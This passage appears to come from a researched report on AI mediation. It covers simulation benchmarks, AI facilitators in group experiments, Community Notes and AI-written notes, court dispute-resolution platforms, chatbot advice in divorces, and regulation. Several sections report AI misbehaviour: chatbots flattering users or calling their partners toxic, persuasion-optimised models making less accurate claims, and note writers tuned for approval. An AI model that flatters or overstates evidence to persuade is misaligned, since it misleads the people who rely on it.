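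GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of each intervention, and its ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that a good mediator sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. If they are right, rewarding a mediator for immediate gains in agreement would discourage some of its best interventions. But the ratings are open to doubt, because in a comparison on one exercise GPT-4.1 gave itself 4.8 out of 5 as a mediator and two other models 3.8 and 3.9, although one of them produced slightly more agreement.

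ProMediate also cannot show whether the harder bargainer gets more, because all the parties in a conversation had the same bargaining style. Its scores measure how much the parties' positions converged, but not whose position the group moved towards.

### Why simulated parties are weak evidence about people

A language model told to compete loses no money if the talks fail and has no neighbour to face afterwards. It also follows its instructions more single-mindedly than most people would. In AgentMediation, competitive parties almost always failed to settle, but a person who started the day determined to win might give way by the afternoon.

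The results also depend on which model plays the parties. When Chen and colleagues let competitive parties change their approach during the talks, the success rate rose from 18% to 44% with GLM-4-Plus, but only from 8% to 9% with DeepSeek-V3. The simulations don't show which model behaves more like people. Running more simulations would not help, because even 14,000 simulated mediations can give a very precise estimate of one model's behaviour that is wrong for people.

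Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare simulated mediations with human versions of 20 disputes, and the experts usually had no preference. But the human versions were reconstructions that experts had written from case descriptions, because the real sessions were confidential. The test shows that the simulated transcripts look plausible to lawyers, but it doesn't show whether real parties would accept the same terms.

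Simulation is much better suited to testing the mediator's output, because researchers can check whether it favours the longer submission without knowing how people would react to its proposal. They could give it the shopping street dispute with identical facts and vary the shopkeeper's submission from two lines to ten repetitive pages, then do the same for the cycling group, and repeat both tests with the order of submissions reversed. If the mediator's proposal put the fall in footfall at 12% when both submissions were short, and at 20% when only the shopkeeper's was long, the extra pages would have caused the difference.

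## Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can score a group's accuracy by giving it a problem with a known answer. They can then check whether an AI's help makes people right more often or only makes them agree more often.

### Groups that have to pool what they know

In a hidden profile task, each member of a group has some facts that the others lack, and the best option becomes clear only when the members combine them. Real disputes can have the same structure. On the shopping street, perhaps only the shopkeeper knows that his deliveries could come between ten and noon, and only the cycling group knows that few of its members ride then. Neither can know that a compromise is possible until both have spoken. Groups usually do badly at these tasks because they spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows.

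For *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Each city came with ten facts, such as friendly residents or high humidity. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member at the start.

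Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an extra participant or GPT-4o, which posted at least every 90 seconds. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities.

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. The message and the human facilitators produced no significant increase. The AI addressed individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, which may be why more people contributed.

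| Help | Every member added a new fact | Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. Compared with no help, the AI's true effect could plausibly range from 23 points fewer correct choices to 6 points more.

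Missing information was only part of the problem. In 60% of the groups without help, the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron, but only about half as many groups chose it. Points for or against Myloria were also nearly twice as strongly related to the final choice as points for or against Eldoron. This fits earlier research in which people stuck to their first impressions. A mediator could therefore bring out every relevant fact and still not change the parties' minds.

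Agreement was almost useless as a sign of accuracy here. In 254 of the 281 groups, all members reported the same decision, but only 74 groups chose Eldoron, so at least 180 groups unanimously chose the wrong city. Eldoron is the right answer when every fact gets equal weight, but someone who cares a lot about humidity might reasonably choose another city.

### A more successful facilitator

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results with 138 groups of three, each choosing among three candidates for a university job. The researchers told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which left less room for argument about the right answer. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but each member's information pointed to a different candidate.

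After each new message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote that kind of message. It did not know which candidate was best. In some groups everyone saw the same messages from GPT-5, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the 46 groups without help and in 56.5% of the 46 groups with each kind of AI. But this measure combines accuracy with agreement, because a group with two right answers and one wrong answer counts as a failure. Córdova and colleagues report the change in unanimity separately as odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75, which match the counts in the first column of this table.

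| Help | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| AI writing privately | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| AI writing to the group | 38 | 26 | 12 |

When groups agreed, they were right 65% of the time without help and 70% and 68% of the time with the AI. The AI made groups agree much more often but had little effect on how often an agreed choice was right.

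That is still useful. The number of unanimous groups rose by 14 or 15, and the number that were both unanimous and right rose by 11. If the AI had only pushed divided groups into picking a candidate at random, about a third of the extra agreements would have been right. But unanimous mistakes also rose slightly, and a group that agrees on a mistake has less reason to reconsider than one that is still divided.

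Some groups reached the right answer without sharing much evidence. With the private facilitator, 33 groups finished with at most one member who had seen enough to identify candidate A, but 15 of them still chose A unanimously. Without help, 6 of 28 such groups did. The other members may have trusted the one who had the evidence. Colleagues on a hiring committee can often take each other's word, but a shopkeeper and a cycling group in a dispute have less reason to.

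Several differences between the two experiments could explain their results. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages. Their task was probably easier too, because one member always began with a reason to favour the right candidate, whereas everyone in the city task began by favouring the wrong city.

Parties to a dispute also usually start with different views, but everyone in these experiments wanted the group to find the best option, and nobody gained by hiding a fact. If the shopkeeper's private records match the counter's 12%, he has a financial reason not to mention them, and a friendly prompt is unlikely to make him share them.

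### Community Notes and agreement across a divide

Community Notes lets volunteers add corrections or context to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses approval from people who usually disagree as a sign of quality, and shows a note to everyone only if it gets that approval.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model, which predicts each rating as follows:

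*rating = constant + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)*

The constant reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater effect reflects how generous a particular person is. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The program receives no information about anyone's politics. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings by finding the values that best predict who liked what.

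Suppose someone posts that the cycle lane has halved trade on the shopping street, and volunteers write three notes in reply. For simplicity, the constant is 0.5, all rater effects are zero, and the viewpoints are −1 for shopkeepers and +1 for cyclists.

| Note | Shopkeepers | Cyclists | Note effect | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The counter shows a 12% fall" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Footfall fell by about 17.5%" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
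| "The counter shows a 12% fall, though some shops lost more", with a link to the data | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

X publishes notes with a note effect of at least 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In this example, X would publish the second and third notes but not the first.

A high note effect means people approve of a note more than their viewpoints and general generosity can explain. The note may be accurate and well sourced, but people on both sides might also like it because it is polite or because they share the same mistake. The formula can't separate these reasons, so it would publish a popular but false figure of 17.5%. The third note shows that careful wording and a source can sometimes make an unwelcome fact acceptable to both sides.

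Wojcik and colleagues recognised that large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful if it fits what they already believe, so they tested the notes in survey experiments. People who saw a note the algorithm had selected were less likely to agree with the claims in a potentially misleading post, and the effects were similar in size to those of journalists' fact-checks. When Twitter used the system, people who saw the notes were also less likely to share the posts. This is good evidence that the notes influence readers, but unless the notes were right, it doesn't show that readers became better informed.

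### Accuracy and the notes that nobody sees

Some direct evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The study found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But writers can easily find authoritative sources on vaccines, so notes about a war or an election might be less accurate. The figure also doesn't show how much the algorithm helps. If 97% of the rejected notes were accurate too, selecting notes approved by people with different viewpoints would have added nothing to accuracy.

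Most Community Notes on X never appear publicly. Among notes by human writers that had at least ten ratings or had received a verdict, X rated 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who run the program. About 80% were undecided. These figures do not show how many of the undecided notes were true, but a true note can fail to be rated helpful for several reasons.

One is lack of attention. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of publication, and 54% of all undecided notes have fewer. The algorithm is also deliberately cautious about notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the algorithm's penalty works like adding about nine ratings that pull every note effect towards zero. If people like a note 0.6 points more than the rest of the formula predicts, its estimated note effect would be only about 0.32 with ten real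 ratings, which is too low for publication, and about 0.49 with 40.

An extra favourable rating from someone on the note's own side can lower the note effect. The penalty on the note effect is five times as strong as the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm tends to attribute approval to viewpoint where it can. This makes it harder for one side to publish a note by numbers alone, an advantage over a mediator that counts messages. But a true note that mostly pleases one side, like the plain report of the counter's reading, may never qualify.

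The rewards for raters may also make their agreement less informative. From September 2022, volunteers needed enough standing to write notes. They gained standing when their ratings matched a note's final verdict and lost it when they didn't. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained had less extreme viewpoints on average. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, ratings also became less predictable from viewpoint, as the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

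Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, meaning that people in the minority began to rate notes as they expected the majority to. If so, their ratings no longer met the jury theorem's requirement of independence. However, viewpoint would also predict ratings less well if people had started to judge notes more on their merits. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may also have changed who took part and what they argued about. Established raters shifted more than newcomers, which supports the explanation based on rewards but doesn't prove it.

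### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested one such program from November 2025 to January 2026. The program searched for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note and wrote one if so. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

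Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 points higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage was similar among raters on the left. Among raters on the right it was only about 0.01 points, although Li and Bakker describe the advantage as extending across the political spectrum.

X published a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). Timing probably explains at least part of the gap. The program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually appeared later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores. The difference in how many would have qualified for publication was not significant.

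We can learn more about accuracy from the reasons raters gave. They praised the AI's notes for good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and criticised them less often as argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But among ratings that were not fully favourable, they marked the AI's notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% against 22.6%). The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from sources and tone, not from fewer perceived mistakes. Raters also called its notes unnecessary more often, sometimes because the AI had tried to correct a joke.

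By June 2026, a single AI program, the Community Notes team's own Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes X published. Miller and colleagues report that it did this with only 22% of the ratings because it is very selective about what it submits. In the largest stream of posts, for example, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes for 8,981 of them, and X published notes on 946.

Several stages of this process select for approval. The developers trained one of the two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Another model predicts whether a draft will earn the "helpful" label and rejects those with poor chances. After submission, the program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. A true note with poor early ratings may therefore be deleted before many people have judged it.

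Other stages do check facts. The writing models search the web and can produce no note if the evidence is too weak. If a note claims that a picture is out of context, another check requires the source to contain exactly the same picture. These checks probably prevent some mistakes, but Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views, not by whether published notes are true.

Cross-party approval may become a worse sign of accuracy once a program learns to produce it. A human volunteer who wants approval may have to find good evidence, while a model trained on thousands of verdicts might also learn which phrases and sources raters like. There is no evidence here that this has made notes less accurate. Professional fact-checkers could test this by grading random samples of human and AI notes, both published and unpublished, without knowing who wrote them.

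X has also begun to combine drafting with criticism, much as the Habermas Machine does. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature from February 2026 in which X's AI model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. Volunteers can point out factual errors, but they can also ask for changes that make the note more popular but less accurate.

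### Arguing with people about false beliefs

A mediator might instead talk to each party about the evidence. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that specific evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

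This is strong evidence that facts can change the minds of people who seem committed to a false belief, but the change is partial. Someone who began with a confidence of 80 out of 100 would finish at 64 after an average fall, and so would still think the theory was probably true. A mediator who had one such conversation with the shopkeeper should not expect him to accept the counter's figure straight away.

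An AI can be persuasive without being accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Developers who rewarded a mediator for moving the parties towards the evidence could therefore end up with one that exaggerates the evidence. They would need to score the accuracy of its claims separately from how well it persuades people.

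### Correcting one party before the other

It is unclear how well these results would carry over to mediation. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory in a private chat usually loses no money and has no opponent who could take advantage of the change. But if the shopkeeper accepts that footfall fell by 12% rather than 30%, his claim for rent relief shrinks. He may also suspect that the mediator has taken the cycling group's side, particularly if he doesn't know that it is also correcting the group's 5% figure.

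A private correction would at least spare him embarrassment. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, some participants felt pressured or singled out when the AI merely asked them in front of the group to contribute. Being corrected in front of an opponent could be considerably worse. In the hiring experiment, though, participants who received private messages from the AI rated it lower on average than participants with a shared facilitator did, and some disliked that it gave each member different messages. Those messages contained no corrections, so the reaction in a real dispute might be stronger.

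The order of the corrections could also affect the deal. Suppose the mediator persuades the shopkeeper on Monday and plans to speak to the cycling group on Tuesday, but the parties meet on Monday evening. The shopkeeper will argue for 12% and the group for 5%, and splitting the difference gives 8.5%. The mediator has told the truth, but correcting only one side has moved the compromise from 5.5 points too high to 3.5 points too low. Correcting both sides before they bargain would avoid this, though one side may still be easier to persuade.

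Researchers could test this directly by giving pairs of people opposing financial interests and different false estimates of the same quantity. An AI would then correct one party first, correct both privately, or show the evidence to both together. The most useful things to measure would be what each person believes afterwards, how impartial the AI seems, and which party the final terms favour.

### Proposals for supplying facts

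The Habermas Machine does not check facts, but Tessler and colleagues suggest several ways for future systems to provide information. Some are based on methods already used in human deliberation. Citizens' assemblies hear from a range of experts, and organisers of deliberative polls give balanced briefing material to a representative sample of people, who discuss an issue before giving their opinions.

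An AI could play a similar role before the group meets. It could explain the topic to each person, help them test their assumptions and counter misinformation. It could draw on material that the organisers have checked, which the parties can inspect and challenge in advance, or search the web, which can cover questions that nobody expected. It could also help people express their views, which might reduce the advantage of those who write well.

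Tessler and colleagues also suggest a side discussion, modelled on Community Notes, where participants could challenge each other's factual claims. An AI could help them find sources, or it could combine their objections into a single note. A voting method like the Habermas Machine's would then identify the notes with broad support, which would go to the main group.

This would suit a large assembly better than a two-party dispute. Community Notes can separate a note's quality from its viewpoint only because it has many ratings from each person on many subjects. With one shopkeeper, one cycling group and no earlier ratings, a mediator could not tell whether the shopkeeper rejected a note because it was poor or because it hurt his case. If a note needed support from both sides, the shopkeeper could still keep the counter's reading out of the main discussion. It might be safer to admit any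 claim with a source the participants can check, and to display objections next to it.

Tessler and colleagues warn that providing facts could become a way of "cooking the books", by unfairly silencing minority views or taking decisions away from people. This could happen even if all the facts were true. An AI could correctly tell the street's residents that footfall fell by only 12% and that accidents have halved, but leave out that the lane blocks a wheelchair ramp. The few residents who use the ramp would then find it harder to get a hearing. Tessler and colleagues also warn that one-to-one coaching adds a risk of manipulation, because people may come to trust an assistant that builds rapport with them.

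A mediator could reduce the first risk by asking every participant which facts they want it to look up, then publishing all the questions and answers. It should also keep factual corrections separate from judgments about what people want. A resident who wrongly believes that accidents have risen may still have a good reason to oppose the lane, so correcting the belief should not remove the objection from the record.

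## AI mediation in use: courts, online platforms and professional rules

Courts and companies were settling disputes online long before language models could draft a compromise. Most of the schemes with published results use fairly simple software to carry messages and documents, and people make the decisions. Their record still matters for AI mediation because the organisations that run them mostly publish settlement rates, speed and satisfaction, and would probably judge an AI mediator by the same measures.

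### Small claims in Utah

Utah began piloting online dispute resolution for small claims in September 2018. ADRIC, a Canadian dispute resolution institute, describes software that parties first use to try to negotiate a settlement. If they fail, they use it to exchange information and evidence, which narrows the questions of fact and law left for a court to decide at a hearing.

Exchanging evidence could improve accuracy, since a defendant who sees a lender's records may spot a payment the lender forgot to count. But this works only if the defendant takes part. The vast majority of Utah's small claims are about debts, and only 36% of defendants registered on the platform, according to early data reported by RSI, an American organisation that studies court mediation. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment for the other side.

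The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) describes how easily a defendant can lose by default. A woman named Thompson had 14 days to register or risk a default judgment. The warning was in the middle of the third page of a five-page summons packet, and the web address for registering had 55 characters and was case-sensitive. She missed the warning, and the court ordered Action Rent to Own, the company claiming the money, to take it from her wages.

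Thompson's case is an extreme example of a process that favours the more active party. A lender that files many claims soon learns how the system works, while most defendants use it once. Nobody on the defendant's side checks whether the lender has the right person or the right amount.

Utah let outside researchers test whether ordinary people could use the platform by watching them try it, as Griffin and Pish report in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*. According to RSI, the researchers found serious problems at several points and a need for better design and more information. Such testing is a useful check on fairness, but it does not show whether the debts were real.

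Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* reports that the average online settlement was 5% higher than the underlying claim. The extra may be court fees and interest, which a judgment could also have included, and a settlement may give the defendant more time to pay. But an average above the full claim suggests that defendants rarely negotiated large reductions. If some of them had a good defence and didn't know it, their settlements would still count as successes.

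### Why settlement rates are hard to compare

In 2016, the court in Franklin County, Ohio, became the first in America to adopt online dispute resolution, adding it to a long-running mediation programme. The platform costs less than $10,000 a year, according to Big If True's *Some courts are using this online tool to end debt collection cases* (2020). Ohio and Utah counted different things, so the article's figures for them are not directly comparable, although Ohio's look far better.

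| Scheme | What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (Big If True) | Settlement during or after online talks | About 2,500 cases served on defendants | 13% |
| Utah (RSI) | Settlement or voluntary dismissal | Cases in which the defendant registered | 50% |
| Franklin County (Big If True) | Resolution through the programme | About 1,500 users | 75–80% |

If 36% of defendants register and half of their cases end in settlement or dismissal, the platform has helped to resolve at most 18% of all cases. A court could therefore advertise the same results as 50% or 18%. The lower figure is fairer for a scheme meant to help people who would otherwise not take part.

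Even 18% would overstate the platform's effect if some of those people would have settled without it. Suppose a court offers the platform to 1,000 defendants, of whom 360 register and 180 settle or have their case dismissed. In another 1,000 similar cases with no platform, 150 end the same way. The platform has then raised the rate from 15% to 18%, an increase of three percentage points.

The share of Franklin County tax cases ending in default judgment fell from 54% to 44% after the platform arrived, according to The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022). This is encouraging, because people who respond to a claim can at least dispute it. But the court may have changed its letters at the same time, or the city may have pursued different taxpayers. A comparison with similar cases that stayed offline would help rule out these explanations. If the default rate in those cases also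 fell by ten points, the platform probably made no difference.

The Markup requested data from about 80 court agencies, and only 19 answered. Courts with good results may have been more willing to reply, and results varied widely even among those that did.

Courts could get better evidence by offering a platform to randomly chosen parties, as researchers did with mediation in Maryland, and comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Utah's courts completed a multi-year review with help from the National Center for State Courts, according to the State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload*. Reviewers could also test accuracy by comparing the amounts in a random sample of settled debts with the original contracts and payment records.

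### A tribunal and automatic bargaining

Unlike Utah's platform, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal can decide cases as well as help people settle them. Parties can negotiate online or get help from a human case manager, and if they still disagree, a tribunal member makes a binding decision. The tribunal is independent, but the provincial government sets its funding, according to the tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2024/2025*.

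The tribunal publishes a monthly survey of people who have been through the process. In its August 2026 *Participant Survey*, it described satisfaction as strong in most areas and said it was working on delays. Only 28 people responded, down from 50 in March. If 80% of a random sample of that size were satisfied, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. People who choose to answer a survey are also not a random sample. They can report whether the process was easy to use, but they are less able to judge whether it treated the other side fairly.

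Companies handle far more disputes than either scheme does. *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026) reports that eBay's online system processed about 60 million a year at its peak. The paper also describes automated negotiation, in which each side privately enters the sums it would accept and an algorithm looks for an overlap. If a buyer would take £40 or more and a seller would pay up to £60, the software might settle the dispute at £50.

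Neither side sees the other's figure, so a party can name its real limit with less fear that the other side will exploit it. There is also no mediator to misreport what a party said. But the algorithm has no information about what happened. If the seller sent the right item and owes nothing, the dispute will still settle at £50 if the seller would rather pay than argue.

Other systems use more information to suggest terms. In India, SAMA analyses case data, predicts outcomes and suggests resolutions, according to Cho and colleagues. The Brazilian platform +Acordo assesses the details of a claim against preset criteria, then proposes a settlement. Rechtwijzer, a Dutch system that has closed, asked people for their positions and priorities and used the answers to find points of agreement.

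The basis for an AI mediator's suggestions affects what they can get right. A system that learns from past cases may forecast a court's decision well, but if tenants have often settled for less than the law allows, it could treat low settlements as normal. If a system uses preset criteria, its suggestions depend heavily on who sets those criteria. A system that relies on the parties' stated priorities may find a good trade without checking either side's account of the facts.

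### Parties who consult a chatbot alone

Many people now ask a chatbot about their dispute before they see a lawyer or mediator. The Family Mediation Council, the umbrella body for family mediators in England and Wales, says mediators report that a growing number of separating couples do this for advice on parenting, money and property. In a November 2026 news release, it urged couples not to rely on chatbots for "life-changing decisions".

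Lawyers have similar complaints. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law, which makes cases harder to settle. In Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce*, British lawyers say negotiations take longer for much the same reason. Stenlund's *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes complaints from US family lawyers that faulty AI-written arguments create extra work and raise clients' bills.

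Unrealistic expectations could block a deal even if both people are reasonable. Suppose a couple has £200,000 to divide, and each spouse's chatbot, given only that spouse's side of the story, suggests that a court would award that spouse 60%. Each expects £120,000, so any division will leave at least one of them feeling cheated, and a mediator who proposes an equal split will disappoint both.

A chatbot may also affect whether people try mediation. The University of Sussex's *AI as a Legal Advisor* describes a client of the university's law clinic who knew she had a right to go to court but had not considered mediation. The clinic suspects AI sometimes suggests court as the first option, whereas most solicitors would treat it as the last.

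Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service in England and Wales, is particularly worried about flattery. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports her warning that chatbots could turn people acting in good faith into "intransigent" litigants and encourage domestic abusers. The sycophancy experiments make this plausible, but they did not measure whether disputes settled.

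Some lawyers have seen the opposite. In Briefly's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce*, the attorney Jill Seiferth says that many people run messages through ChatGPT before sending them to an ex, and that this has made exchanges less emotional and more productive. Both kinds of report could be true, since the effect may depend on whether someone asks "Was I right?", which may make them more stubborn, or "How do I say this without starting a fight?", which may calm them.

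None of these reports measures how often AI prevents a settlement. Lawyers mostly meet people who still need a lawyer, so they won't hear from couples who used a chatbot and then settled on their own. Lawyers and mediators also compete with chatbots for work. According to a report covered in Legal Futures' *"No vision" on use of AI by family justice system*, researchers can't examine how cases differ when litigants use AI unless the courts record that use. Even with such records, AI's effect would be hard to isolate, because people who turn to a chatbot may already have been angrier or poorer than others.

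National Magazine's *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada* proposes, as a remedy, a court-run AI mediator that would search only verified laws and decisions, cite a source for every claim and show both spouses the same calculation. The shared calculation would solve the problem of two spouses each expecting 60%. But the system would not reveal a hidden bank account, so even a correct calculation could be based on a false income.

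The proposal would also make AI mediation a step in every proceeding, though judges would decide when it applies and urgent matters would skip it. If every court started at once, researchers would have few similar cases without AI mediation to compare. Starting in a few randomly chosen courts would avoid this.

### Professional guidance and confidentiality

Mediators who use AI have some guidance, though it is mostly general. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) does not assess individual tools because there are too many and they change too quickly. It tells mediators to check AI output by hand, get clients' consent, find out where a tool stores data and consider whether using it could make them appear partial.

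Checking by hand should catch a wrong date or an invented remark. It is less likely to catch a small, consistent bias, such as a summary tool's tendency to give more space to whoever spoke first. A mediator would have to compare many summaries with full records to notice that. The American Model Standards forbid mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact. That rule would not obviously cover a mediator who passes on an AI's mistake in good faith.

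Duncan and colleagues consider summarising submissions for a mediator a low-risk and largely uncontroversial use of AI, and say that predicting outcomes or scoring credibility needs more scrutiny. The order bias in AI summaries of parliamentary debates is a reason to disagree that summarising is low-risk. Cho and colleagues also interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors about summaries of real disputes on the site. The editors looked for details such as how people had judged sources and who had broken the rules, and said the AI summaries often missed points specific to their community.

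Confidentiality rules can make such mistakes harder to find. Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law* (2026) tells people in New South Wales, Australia, that they cannot use AI to record or transcribe mediation. This rule protects people who speak frankly, but without a transcript it is hard to prove that a summary misreported someone.

Parties can also leak information by accident. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement, mediation*, Kim warns that lawyers who paste case files into a commercial chatbot may expose trade secrets or lose the legal protection for their communications with clients. She adds that a commercial dispute often depends on one fact in an obscure document, and that AI can search years of transactions in seconds. A blanket ban on AI would therefore remove a good way to get the facts right. Kim recommends agreeing on rules, contract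 terms and checks before the mediation starts.

### The law on AI mediators

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers some AI used in mediation. It treats AI as high-risk when a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution (mediation, arbitration and other methods of settling disputes outside court) is also high-risk, but the Act's introductory text limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

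A system that estimates what a tenant could win in court and proposes a binding settlement would probably qualify. One that only keeps time and invites quiet people to speak probably would not, because it does not interpret facts or law. The Act also exempts some tools that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, so whether a summary tool qualifies may depend on how the mediator uses it.

Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must provide for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The accuracy requirement is one of the few legal duties that would make the developer of an AI mediator measure something other than agreement, though the developer would still have to choose a suitable measure. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind,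 so suppliers need to check which date now applies.

In England and Wales, private services face fewer constraints. Hilborne reports that Byrom looked at eight companies that an official tracker lists as providing family law services. Only three plausibly offered dispute resolution, and legal services regulation covered none of them. The competition regulator had opened an investigation into one company over concerns that it was misleading consumers. Byrom also found that people who rely on general chatbots such as ChatGPT for legal information before going to court have no redress if that information harms them.

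### Developers' own rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not flatter users and should take an objective point of view by default. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political and moral divides. Under it, Claude should be even-handed but avoid false balance. Avoiding false balance would favour telling both sides in the shopping street dispute about the counter's 12%.

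Anthropic's document also covers the case where Claude acts for one person in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but does not represent its interests, which is closer to a lawyer's role than a mediator's. If the shopkeeper and the cycling group shared one chat, Claude would be serving both, and this rule would not settle which to correct first or what to keep confidential.

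Written rules also don't guarantee that an AI will follow them. Anthropic's research found that Claude sometimes described users' partners as toxic or narcissistic, according to InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The report adds that Anthropic has since adjusted Claude to stay neutral more often and not to accept a user's judgment automatically. Telling Claude about the same quarrel from each partner's side would test whether the change worked.
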